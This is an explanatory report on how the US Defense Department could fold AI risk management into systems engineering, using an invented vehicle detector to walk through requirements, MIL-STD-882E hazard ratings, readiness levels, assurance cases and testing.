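# Integrating AI risk management into systems engineering at the US Defense Department

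## How the department engineers systems and what AI risk management adds

The US Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys its weapons, vehicles, sensors and software through the defense acquisition system, a large body of rules and offices. Systems engineering is the technical discipline within that system, in which engineers turn a need into written requirements and a design, then prove that the built system meets the requirements. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), put planned spending on the costliest weapon programs at over $2.4 trillion and the average wait for a first usable capability at more than 12 years.

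Some of these systems now contain AI. An AI-enabled system is a military system in which at least one function depends on a trained model, which is software that gets its behavior from examples instead of written instructions. Officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. AI risk management is the work of finding, measuring, reducing and monitoring the ways an AI component can fail or cause harm, from data collection to retirement. It overlaps much of systems engineering, since both aim at systems that do their job and don't hurt the wrong people. Difficulties arise in deciding what to write down at the start, what counts as proof and when the work ends, because the department has firm habits on all three.

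### From a need to a fielded system

One hypothetical but ordinary product is a stabilized camera on a mast that lets the crew of a scout vehicle watch a road from a few kilometers away. It has lenses, motors, a screen and some conventional software, and no AI.

Systems engineering at the department begins with a need, such as a military service deciding that scouts must be able to see vehicles at a certain range, day and night. For years, needs of joint interest went through a department-wide process in which the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, approved the performance requirements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the secretary of defense ordered an end to that process and told each military department to start reviewing its own within 90 days. Under either arrangement, someone writes the requirements as "shall" statements,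 such as "The camera shall resolve a truck at four kilometers" or "The camera shall work from −30 to 50 degrees Celsius."

A program office, the team that manages the purchase and engineering of one system, then turns those sentences into a specification and a contract. Its engineers divide each requirement among the lens, the motor and the software, and keep a record that links every requirement to a part of the design and a test. At technical reviews, the contractor presents the design and the engineers check it against the requirements.

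Major weapons also pass three formal gates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, Milestone A opens a phase for maturing technology and reducing risk, Milestone B opens engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C opens production and deployment, with operations and support afterward. Milestone B is the most important because it formally starts the program and commits substantial funding, according to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. The official who decides at each gate is called the milestone decision authority, and for the largest programs this has usually been the service's senior acquisition official.

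Developmental testing takes place during design and building to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. The contractor and the program office put the camera in a heat chamber, shake it, and compare the results with the specifications. In operational testing, real users try the camera in realistic conditions to determine whether it works for the mission. A service test organization separate from the program office runs these trials, and the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office independent of the programs, oversees operational and live-fire testing. A camera can pass every laboratory check and still fail operational testing, for example because its screen is hard to read in bright sun and no requirement covered that.

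Approval involves several decisions by different people. The decision authority agrees to full-rate production. A senior official formally accepts the cyber risk of running the system by granting the authority to operate. The service then fields the camera, and sustainment begins. This is normally the longest stage of the camera's life and includes spare parts, repairs and software patches. Engineers review changes and sometimes order a retest, but the working assumption is that the fielded camera is the same as the one tested, apart from some wear.

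The department is changing who holds these powers. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 gives new "portfolio acquisition executives" authority to direct program outcomes, move money and adjust system features. MilitarySpot's *Reform Means a Focus on Warfighter Success* (2026) quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that authority would run directly from the program manager to this executive. The U.S. Air Force (2026) announced in July that it had given its own executives the new title. One official can now trade features against money and schedule with fewer people to persuade, which matters for any practice, AI-related or not, that takes time and that no rule protects.

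A known weakness of this sequence is that users may not get to try the product until very late. The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers is an expensive example. GAO reports that the program produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which did not meet soldiers' needs, and that these units will go into storage, except for some that the Army may use for testing.

### The acquisition pathways

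Some systems don't go through the full process. Since January 2020 the department has offered six acquisition pathways, each a set of rules for running a program. They cover urgent needs, a "middle tier" of rapid prototyping and fielding, major capabilities, software, business systems and services. According to GAO, weapon programs can use four of them. Program managers choose a pathway to suit the product and, with approval, may combine several, so the mast could follow one pathway and its software another.

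Middle-tier programs are supposed to finish within five years, but GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered this pathway between 2018 and 2025 with immature technologies.

The Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main way of buying software in short, repeated releases, is the important route for AI. A March 2025 memorandum from the secretary made it the preferred choice for the software components of weapon systems. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes its two phases. In the planning phase, the program writes strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and support, and assesses the software's value to users. In the execution phase, developers build, test and release in quick cycles, starting with a "minimum viable product", the smallest version worth fielding.

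In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier report with the same short title, an acquisition official said this was the preferred pathway for AI too. It suits AI better than the hardware route does, but not perfectly. In the same report, officials from two of the department's technology offices warned against rushing to a minimum viable product for AI that supports combat operations. Such a system needs a lot of data before it can do anything useful, and it may behave unexpectedly after release.

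### Risk, and a detector for the camera

Engineers usually assess a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a bad event by its consequence, or by plotting the two on a grid. Suppose the mast motor jams about once in 500 hours, and each jam leaves the crew without a picture for ten minutes. Over a 5,000-hour life, the crew would lose the picture about ten times, for a total of 100 minutes. A better bearing that halves the jam rate would save 50 of those minutes, and the program manager can weigh that against the bearing's price. This calculation works because motors jam for physical reasons that testers can reproduce, and because motors from the same production line are much alike.

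The example now gains one component, a vehicle detector. A trained model examines the camera's picture, draws a box around anything it classifies as a vehicle, and shows a confidence score beside the box. A human operator looks at the box and decides whether to report a sighting. The detector only advises and controls no weapon. It is also invented, but it resembles Maven, a much larger real project that the department set up in 2017. Maven detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity.

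Developers train the detector on labeled images instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like. In GAO's example, developers show a model many images labeled as submarines, perhaps from different angles, and staff check which identifications are right so that the model improves. Conventional software, by contrast, produces the same result each time from the instructions in its code. With the detector, the likelihood part of the risk calculation depends on where the crew is operating. If the detector misses 2 percent of vehicles in clear air and 30 percent in fog, and a tenth of patrols are foggy, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 4.8 percent. If the same vehicle moves to a coast where half the patrols are foggy, the rate rises to 16 percent, even though the software has not changed. This is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained or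 tested on and those it meets in use.

The fog figure is known here. Conditions that no one thought to sample, such as a new camouflage net, are harder because the likelihood of failure is unknown. Consequence is also hard to estimate because it depends on what the operator is doing. A missed truck matters little if the operator is also scanning the road, but it matters a great deal if the operator has stopped scanning after months of accurate boxes.

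### What AI risk management calls for

The most widely used general framework for AI risk management in the United States comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian standards agency. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it.

Govern covers policies, roles, training and accountability, including who answers for a decision about risk and how an organization retires a system safely. NIST explains that Govern applies at every stage, while the other functions apply to particular systems. Map means establishing the context: what the system is for, who will use it, the limits of its knowledge, and how likely and how large each impact might be. Map therefore keeps the idea of judging risk by likelihood and consequence, and adds that the estimates should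 draw on past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. After mapping, an organization should be able to make a first decision on whether to build the system.

Measure means testing the system before deployment and regularly during operation, and stating the uncertainty of the results. Developers should also document how far the results generalize beyond the conditions of development and record the risks they will not or cannot measure, two provisions that would be unfamiliar in many specifications. Manage means acting on the results by recalibrating the system, limiting the harm or withdrawing the system. Once governance is in place, users of the framework may perform the functions in whatever order helps and should keep returning to them, whereas Milestones A, B and C proceed in only one direction.

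The department has its own documents. It adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020, on the recommendation of the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory group. JAIC's *A Closer Look*, a short statement from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the department's lead office for AI, gives the wording. Applied to the detector, they come out roughly like this:

- Responsible: people exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the system's development and use. The operator and the commander own the sighting report, whatever the box showed.
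- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. Developers would check, for instance, whether the model marks farm tractors as military trucks in regions with few training images.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. Someone in the program office can find out which images trained the model.
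- Reliable: the system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for its entire life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and disengage or deactivate the system. The crew can switch off the boxes and still have a camera.

An engineer would find much of this familiar. "Well-defined uses" is close to what a specification already contains. But "traceable" has a different meaning in systems engineering, where tracing connects a requirement to the part that fulfills it and the test that confirms it. With the detector, an engineer can trace "find trucks at four kilometers" to a test but not to any particular part of the model, so the engineer has to trace it back through the training data instead. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, compared the principles with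 NIST's draft vocabulary and concluded that only "responsible" and "traceable" were unique to the department's mission. It proposed adapting the other three to NIST's terms.

The May 2021 memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021) set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice through Responsible AI, the department's name for its approach to safe, lawful and trustworthy AI. The governance tenet covers oversight, accountability and incentives for adoption. The warfighter trust tenet covers training and a test framework that includes real-time monitoring, confidence metrics and user feedback. The tenet on the AI product and acquisition life cycle calls for tools and policies that apply Responsible AI throughout a purchase "through a systems engineering and risk management approach", so the department's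 written policy already called for integrating the two in 2021. The requirements validation tenet calls for writing Responsible AI into requirements, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council approves. The other two tenets concern a trained workforce and cooperation with allies, industry and universities.

The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in 2022. This plan, which is not an acquisition pathway despite its name, divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. According to GAO, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI policy and adoption in the department, provides central guidance, while the military services and defense agencies do the work and find the people and money for it. The plan justified this effort partly on the grounds that trust would overcome hesitancy and speed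 up adoption. GAO has since found problems with collaboration and staffing. A January 2026 strategy keeps the term Responsible AI but puts more emphasis on speed.

NIST's document is voluntary, the principles are a sentence or two each, and the 64 lines of effort assign work to offices, so none of them works like a specification. They would affect the manager of the detector program mainly through whatever parts are written into a requirement, a test plan or a contract.

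### Where the two approaches differ

| | Conventional component (the camera) | Component with a trained model (the detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Where behavior comes from | Engineers fix it in a specification and build to that | The model learns it from labeled examples |
| What counts as evidence | Mostly pass or fail against each requirement | Error rates with a margin of uncertainty, for stated conditions |
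| When it is finished | At delivery, apart from repairs and planned upgrades | Not at delivery, since conditions change and developers retrain the model |

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Air Force, concluded that the basic principles of systems engineering apply equally to AI. Military testers already work with probabilities, such as a radar's probability of detection or a missile's probability of hitting. But for a radar they also have a physical theory that predicts performance between the points they tested, and they mostly lack one for a trained model. If a model finds 95 of 100 trucks in a trial, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent, and that range holds only for conditions like those of the trial.

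The committee still saw enough differences to call for a new approach to several parts of testing. It found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and it found that knowing "what requirements to test against" is persistently difficult when behavior is statistical and may shift with new data. This difficulty can arise even when a model doesn't learn in the field, since many models stay fixed between releases while the conditions around them change.

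Some of the mismatch has little to do with AI. In its work on ships, aircraft and satellites, GAO draws a similar contrast between linear development, where requirements are fixed up front, and the iterative development it found at leading companies, where requirements change as the companies learn how well the product works. So when a program handles AI badly, the cause may be a problem that would have hurt any modern product, and only part of the remedy would be specific to AI.

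### Culture and the rival explanations

People who write about this problem often blame culture. The 2021 memorandum said the principles must become established in "organizational culture" as well as in technology, and NIST's govern function includes cultivating a culture of risk management. Culture can be tested as an explanation only if the word refers to something an outsider could observe. Here, engineering culture means shared habits about what counts as evidence, who may accept a risk, and when a system is finished. A reviewer can check these habits by reading what a test report had to contain before a board accepted it, looking up who signed the system's release, and seeing whether the budget includes monitoring after delivery.

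At least four other causes could produce the same signs. Law and policy may require a fixed baseline or leave no room in a plan for retraining. The department may lack qualified staff; the National Academies found that the Air Force had no service-wide cadre of AI experts. Incentives may reward the wrong behavior. The methods may also be immature, in which case even an open-minded office could not specify how the detector should perform under conditions nobody has sampled.

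Published accounts tend not to separate incentives, rules and habits. GAO calls the reasons for flawed weapon programs "both structural and cultural", but its main example is a budget process that rewards offices for committing money quickly so that another program doesn't get it. That is an incentive, and a newcomer with no military habits would respond to it the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) reports that analysts disagree on whether a decade of reform has improved matters, and that the skeptics mostly blame bureaucracy and process, which could mean rules, habits or both.

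The detector example shows how one might distinguish between the explanations. Suppose its program office has set aside no money to check error rates after delivery. If a funding rule forbids the spending, changing the rule should change the behavior fairly soon. If the office has nobody who can design the checks, similar offices with such people should already be running them. If the manager would lose budget or schedule by asking, the checks should appear wherever a senior official protects the money. If the methods don't exist, well-staffed private companies should be unable to run the checks either. Real cases will be messier, partly because habits have causes of their own. After decades of rules that treated delivery as the end, almost anyone would learn to stop there. But if offices still stop at delivery when the rules allow the checks, the staff can do them, nobody suffers for asking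 and a workable method exists, habit is the most likely remaining explanation.

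## Requirements, hazard analysis and readiness reviews for systems that learn

An engineer who receives the requirement "The camera shall resolve a truck at four kilometers" first turns it into figures that suppliers can build to. A truck 2.5 meters tall spans an angle of 0.625 milliradians at that distance. If the engineer decides that a person needs 12 pixels across the truck's height to recognize it, each pixel may cover at most about 0.052 milliradians. The engineer gives that figure to the suppliers of the lens and the sensor. The supplier of the mast motor must also work to it, because a mast that moves by more than a pixel during an exposure will blur the truck. Each derived requirement gets its own test and its own entry in the traceability record.

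Engineers rely on this record most when something fails or changes. If the camera falls short at four kilometers, they compare each part's performance with its own figure and find the part at fault. If a supplier changes the motor, they look up which tests depend on the motor and repeat only those.

### Where the trace stops

Suppose the specification for the vehicle detector reads "The detector shall find 90 percent of trucks at four kilometers in clear daylight." Engineers can still allocate part of this requirement to the camera and part to the computer, which might have half a second to draw the box. The rest goes to the trained model, and they can't divide it any further. The model is a very long list of numbers adjusted during training. No line of code implements "recognize a truck", and nobody can assign the wheels to one block of numbers and the cab to another, with a specification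 and a test for each.

This matters as soon as the detector starts marking tractors as trucks. The developers have no faulty part to replace, so they add tractor images and retrain the detector. Retraining can change every test result, so last month's good result on trucks at dusk may no longer hold. The safe course is to repeat every test after each retraining, but that is expensive.

Engineers can write requirements for the data instead, such as "The training set shall include 5,000 images of tractors from each region of use." An inspector can count the images, but engineers have to rely on experience to predict how that number will affect the model's behavior. Five thousand images may be too few, or 500 may have been enough, and engineers can find out only by testing the finished model.

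Programs can also write requirements for everything around the model. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) propose a 14-item checklist for this in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, and prepared the paper for the Pentagon's developmental testing office. The items include logging the model's performance, defining what the system does outside the model's safe bounds, setting out how staff will know when to retrain the model, and giving users a way to report errors. The answers shape the test plan. If the program has defined limits for the hardware, testers test to those limits; otherwise they test until the hardware fails. If the program has no procedure for swapping in a new model, testers ask for a demonstration during live testing.

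This is sensible, and a program office could adopt most of it immediately. But none of the 14 items requires a detection rate in a stated condition, so a program could satisfy the whole list with a detector that can't detect trucks in fog. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to pilot the method.

### Severity, probability and who signs

System safety engineers start with the ways a system could hurt someone. Their method comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E. When a contract invokes the standard, its definitions and basic process are mandatory, but its many other analyses apply only if the contract lists them individually.

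The process has eight elements: engineers document their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk of each, identify ways to reduce it, reduce it, verify the reduction, get the remaining risk formally accepted, and manage the risk for the rest of the system's life. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, meaning an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment or the environment. Missing an enemy truck isn't a mishap if it only harms the mission, so much of what can go wrong with the detector falls outside the standard.

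A false box could be a hazard. Suppose the detector marks a farm tractor as a military truck, the operator passes the sighting on, and someone fires at the tractor. Engineers first pick a severity category. The tractor hazard is Catastrophic, the category for a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers permanent partial disability, three or more people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal covers at least one lost workday or a loss of at least $100,000, and Negligible covers anything less.

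Next they choose a probability level, using measured rates where they have them and verbal descriptions ("unlikely, but possible") where they don't. Severity and probability together give the risk level. The numerical ranges below come from an optional appendix.

| Probability over a stated exposure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
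| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose one scout vehicle's camera sees 500 tractors in its working life. The detector mislabels 1 in 200 of them, the operator passes on 1 in 50 of the false boxes, and 1 in 100 of those reports ends in fire. That makes one mishap per million tractors, or a chance of 1 in 2,000 over the vehicle's life. The level is Remote and the risk is Serious. Now the vehicle moves to a region with few training images, where the detector mislabels 1 tractor in 20. The chance rises to 1 in 200, which is Occasional, and the risk becomes High with no change to the software. (Even this calculation is generous, because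 it treats the operator's check as independent of the detector's error. A blurred tractor that fools the model may well fool a person looking at the same screen.)

To reduce the risk, engineers work down a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the hazard out, then to make it rarer or milder, then to add an engineered feature that interrupts the sequence, then to add a warning device. Procedures and training come last. For the detector, the first four options might mean dropping the boxes altogether, retraining on more tractors, suppressing boxes in untested regions, and showing a fog warning. Engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for Catastrophic and Critical hazards. This rule is useful for AI because having an operator check the system's output counts as a procedure.

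The official designated under the department's acquisition instruction must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. The standard also requires a user representative of equivalent rank to formally agree to any Serious or High risk. If a risk proves higher than expected after fielding, the responsible official must accept it again.

So the standard covers systems whose risk changes in use, and a change of mission is among the events that the program office should consider. The tractor hazard should be signed off again when the vehicle moves to a new location. But the higher error rate could go unnoticed, because much of the evidence is supposed to come from mishap reports and user feedback, and a mislabeled tractor that nobody shoots at produces no mishap report.

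### How the standard rates software

The tractor calculation is not enough to meet the standard, which treats software separately. The Department of Defense reasoned that the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Testers can, however, measure a failure rate for the detector, though only for the trial's conditions, which they usually cannot do for conventional code.

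According to a briefing from NDIA, the defense industry's association, engineers first decide how much control the software has over an identified hazard. They combine that with the hazard's severity to get a software criticality index. They then do the work the index requires, with a lower index requiring more, and use the results to reassess the risk.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
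|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no chance for anyone to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: leaves time for an independent safeguard, or needs an immediate operator response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: backed by several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
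| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The detector's category is open to argument. A hurried manager could say that it only advises and belongs in category 4, which gives an index of 3. A careful engineer would object that category 4 is for "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible outcomes, and would choose category 3, with an index of 2. A skeptic would point out that category 3 assumes several independent safeguards, while the detector has one tired operator, and would argue for category 2, with an index of 1. All three are disagreeing about the operator, so the amount of safety work on the model depends on a judgment about the operator rather than on anything about the model.

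Say the skeptic wins. An index of 1 requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing. (An index of 2 drops the code analysis, and an index of 3 drops the design analysis as well.)

Requirements analysis would show whether anyone has set an allowable error rate for tractors, or for fog. It can't define what counts as a truck, because in practice the labeled images do that, including the mislabeled ones. Architecture analysis would show whether the crew can switch the boxes off and whether other systems depend on them. An alert engineer reviewing the design might notice that the software shrinks each picture before the model receives it, which leaves a distant tractor only a few pixels tall. The engineer could learn almost nothing else about how the model handles tractors from a diagram of its layers.

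Code analysis is the most laborious of the four and probably the least informative. It can find errors in the routines that shrink the picture or draw the box, but the code that runs the model would be the same if developers had trained the model to find fishing boats. In an appendix on software, the standard's guidance is to map each safety-significant function to the "module of code" that carries it out. For "recognize a truck", that module is the entire model, so the mapping is correct but useless. Testing is the only required work that bears directly on what the model learned, and it raises statistical problems.

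If a program skips any of this work, the standard requires it to record the gap as a risk. For an index of 1, the risk is High, and the program manager must either pay for the work or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk. The standard has no such rule for work that a program completes but learns nothing from. A safety engineer could still cite the software appendix, under which insufficient evidence should itself count as risk, but the appendix is optional.

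SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a workshop held by a university-based systems engineering research center, made the common recommendation to apply the same safety and certification rigor to AI as to traditional mission-critical capabilities. Equal effort is a reasonable goal, but requiring the same tasks would put much of that effort into the code.

### A revision that has not arrived

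The people responsible for the standard have known about this for years. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, quoted the Air Force materiel command's January 2021 cover letter for a draft replacement, MIL-STD-882F. According to the letter, software hazard analysis had long assumed that software was deterministic, and the existing guidance was "woefully lacking" on machine learning and AI. The draft was to include an AI criticality index, but its writers hadn't finished the index.

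The department then set up a joint working group. Federal agencies must use outside standards where practical, so the group first looked for one. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the group identified 31 candidates, found one that looked viable, and rejected it in December 2022. The only amendment to the existing standard since 2012, Change 1 of September 2023, added wording on civilian harm and made minor edits. Hales's account of the changes includes nothing on machine learning.

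DeLuca and Vega (2024), from the Pentagon's systems engineering office, reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They expected an edition F, and later a G, if the working group recommended a revision and a higher council approved it. In September 2025, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Engineering* page still listed the update as the group's task, and in June 2026, GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still gave Change 1 as the current edition. That edition, the 2012 text with a few paragraphs on civilian harm, was still in force more than five years after the "woefully lacking" letter.

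Meanwhile, guidance on AI has appeared outside the standard. The Navy's ordnance safety office was already investigating AI-specific policy when *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) presented work on analyzing learned functions. Nagy later wrote 14 rigor tasks for AI, running from requirements through algorithm design to testing, each with questions for the developers. The Department of Defense's *UxS Precepts* (2021) has a section on safe machine learning, but the document covers unmanned systems, so it wouldn't apply to a camera on a crewed vehicle. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an introductory online course the department was preparing for safety engineers, which includes a lesson on an AI criticality index that the department's own standard doesn't contain.

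Green also collected proposals for changing the hazard analyses. Safety engineers would examine the data set during the preliminary hazard analysis, when a shortage of tractor images is still easy to fix. They would look for causes of hazards that a motor doesn't have, such as mislabeled images, missing rare cases, or a model that fits its training images too closely to cope with new ones. They would also apply failure analysis to the data as well as to the parts. Green's examples include a real system much like the invented detector, the Ground Based Operational Surveillance System, a mobile camera system that uses machine learning to detect people and vehicles.

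Army aviation reported similar trouble. DSIAC's webinar on that work, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), described policies and regulations in upheaval, a lack of detailed guidance, and a loss of institutional knowledge. Some of the standard's vagueness is unrelated to AI. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), which proposes borrowing from a car safety standard, criticizes MIL-STD-882 for doing little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk.

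Safety engineers themselves wrote the criticism of the old method, which suggests that engineering culture was not the main obstacle. The slow part was the procedure for changing a standard. But the standard only partly excuses program offices, because it lets a service approve tailored rating tables, and a contract can add tasks. An office that wanted a hazard analysis of its training data could have paid for one without waiting for edition F.

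### Readiness levels

Before a program commits to a technology, reviewers assess whether it is mature enough, usually by its technology readiness level on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 7, a prototype has worked in an operational environment, and at level 9, the actual system has worked successfully in operation.

Browne and Bailey argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that this scale misses the most important aspects of AI. Browne is an Air Force test pilot and program manager, and Bailey teaches at the National Intelligence University. They point out that engineers designed the scale mainly for hardware, with an emphasis on integration. A model can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, and the scale doesn't cover data quality, model transparency or user trust.

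The score is a single number, so a reader can't tell from it which environments the demonstration covered, even if a strict reviewer would never award level 7 for fog on the strength of a demonstration in sunshine. This rarely matters much with a motor, because a motor that works in one temperate country will work in the next, but with the detector it could matter more than anything else in the review.

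Browne and Bailey propose five criteria, each with a minimum standard that a system should meet before deployment. Applied to the detector, they look like this:

| Criterion | What assessors would check | Difficulty that Browne and Bailey concede |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the boxes match the commander's intent and legal limits, without a bias against civilian vehicles | Partly a value judgment, and testing can't cover everything |
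| Justified confidence | Whether trials in varied and hostile conditions support the stated error rates | May take thousands of test cases |
| Governance | Who controls model versions, monitors performance and can shut the detector off | Formal processes can turn into "box-checking" |
| Data readiness | Whether training and test images cover the places and seasons of use | Combat data are scarce, and simulated data may mislead |
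| Human readiness | Whether crews know when to distrust a box | Subjective, and hard to assess until late |

Browne and Bailey argue that the framework is feasible with current tools and practices, and they call this a demonstration. Red teams, who act as adversaries to find weaknesses, can probe alignment. Simulators can support confidence, version-tracking software can support governance, statistics on the data set can show its coverage, and training records can show whether crews are prepared. They don't score an actual system, set a passing mark, or check whether two assessors would give the same detector the same grade. Their argument makes it plausible that an office could collect the evidence, but it provides no evidence that the scores would separate detectors that work in the field from those that don't.

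Their best suggestion may be to have an independent team do the scoring, because developers tend to be optimistic about their own systems. They would also let an urgently needed system deploy with a criterion only partly met, as long as the shortfall is recorded. A readiness score doesn't stop a program by itself, and GAO found many middle-tier programs going ahead with immature technologies.

### Building an assurance case for the detector

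An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence attached to each claim. It suits a trained model because it doesn't depend on matching every requirement to a component. A field trial, an audit of the training images and an exercise with real crews can all support the same claim, and a reader can see which claims have no support.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) from CDAO, MITRE and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory set out a version for the department. Every case under their framework has the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. They argue that separate reviews miss problems that cross specialties. For example, cyber testers may never try a subtly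 altered image that causes the model to make an error, while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts without realizing that such an image could make the robot move dangerously.

In the first phase, "prepare for assurance", the detector's team would start an assurance plan, describe the need, and document the system, including foreseeable misuse. It would then record the AI-specific details, such as the model, the data and how people interact with both. Next it would write the claims, decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it, and assign the work, with a schedule and resources. Finally, it would write the rules for monitoring and retraining, well before the detector is finished.

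In the second phase, "establish assurance", the team repeatedly plans an assessment, carries it out, analyzes the results, makes improvements and checks that they worked. Early rounds might test the detector on stored video, and later rounds on a vehicle with a crew. As evidence accumulates, the team submits the case for review and then for acceptance.

The third phase, "Maintain assurance", lasts as long as the detector is in service. Staff watch for changes in the incoming pictures and in the error rate, collect complaints from crews, control which model version runs on which vehicle, and investigate incidents. They reassess the detector at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever an unexpected risk may have appeared. This monitoring addresses the problem of errors that never generate a mishap report, such as the mislabeled tractor, provided that someone funds it.

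A small case for the detector might look like this, with invented figures:

- Top-level claim: in clear weather and light fog, in two named regions, the detector helps crews find vehicles without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in service.
  - Claim 1: it finds at least 90 percent of vehicles within four kilometers in each of those conditions. Evidence: field trial results for each condition, and an audit showing that no trial images came from the training set.
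  - Claim 2: false boxes rarely lead to false reports. Evidence: the hazard log, and an exercise in which testers planted false boxes and counted how many the crews passed on.
  - Claim 3: crews know when the detector is out of its depth. Evidence: a test of the fog warning, and training records.
  - Claim 4: the program will notice if performance falls. Evidence: a funded monitoring plan with a named owner, and a rule that every retrained model repeats the trials behind claim 1.

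The tree restores some of the traceability lost because no one can link "recognize a truck" to a block of code. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can follow claim 1 to a trial and see that heavy fog is out of scope. The same reader can see that the top-level claim no longer covers the vehicle if it moves to a third region.

A case like this may become paperwork for a decision that someone has already made, since a program office with a fielding date has a strong incentive to collect reports that support the date. The framework gives this objection some support. Kapusta and colleagues let developers set the criteria by which others express their confidence, and they prescribe no performance levels, assessment methods or roles. Teams may reuse existing documents, which saves duplicate work but also makes it easy to resubmit old material with only superficial changes. The team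 is also to repeat the second phase until it obtains acceptance, and none of the steps provides for rejecting the system permanently.

In the framework's defense, the loop includes improvements, so a detector that fails a trial is supposed to be improved. Kapusta and colleagues left details open on purpose so that programs could fit their existing safety and testing standards into the case. They acknowledge that practical use will need more detail, and they leave templates and examples to future work. The older method is open to the same abuse, since a program can complete every software task in MIL-STD-882E and learn little about its model. An explicit tree at least makes unsupported claims harder to hide.

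The objection seems strong against the framework as written but weaker against assurance cases in general, because the remedies are fairly ordinary. The reviewer should not report to the program manager, for the reason Browne and Bailey give. The team should also fix its thresholds before it has results. Otherwise, if the detector scores 84 percent in a June trial, the team can set the threshold at 80 in July. If the team had written down 90 percent in March, the office would have to improve the model, narrow its scope, or ask a named official to accept the shortfall.

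## Testing and evaluating AI-enabled systems

Programs normally write their performance thresholds into a test and evaluation master plan, which the program office prepares with a working group of testers. The plan also states how testers will judge the results and which milestone decisions depend on them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the traditional sequence. A system goes back to its engineers if it fails developmental testing and moves on to operational testing if it passes. If it fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing. Once it has passed both, ordinary units start using it. Often years later, the service declares "full operational capability", and development and testing are complete.

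The test plan for the camera's mast can be short. Engineers know how cold thickens grease and how heat expands metal, so if the mast rises smoothly at −30 degrees and at 50, they can expect it to rise at 20. Last year's test results remain valid as long as the supplier changes nothing.

Planners have much less information for designing tests of the detector. They need enough trials to estimate an error rate, under conditions similar to those the crew will meet. They also need to know which results remain valid after the developers retrain the model.

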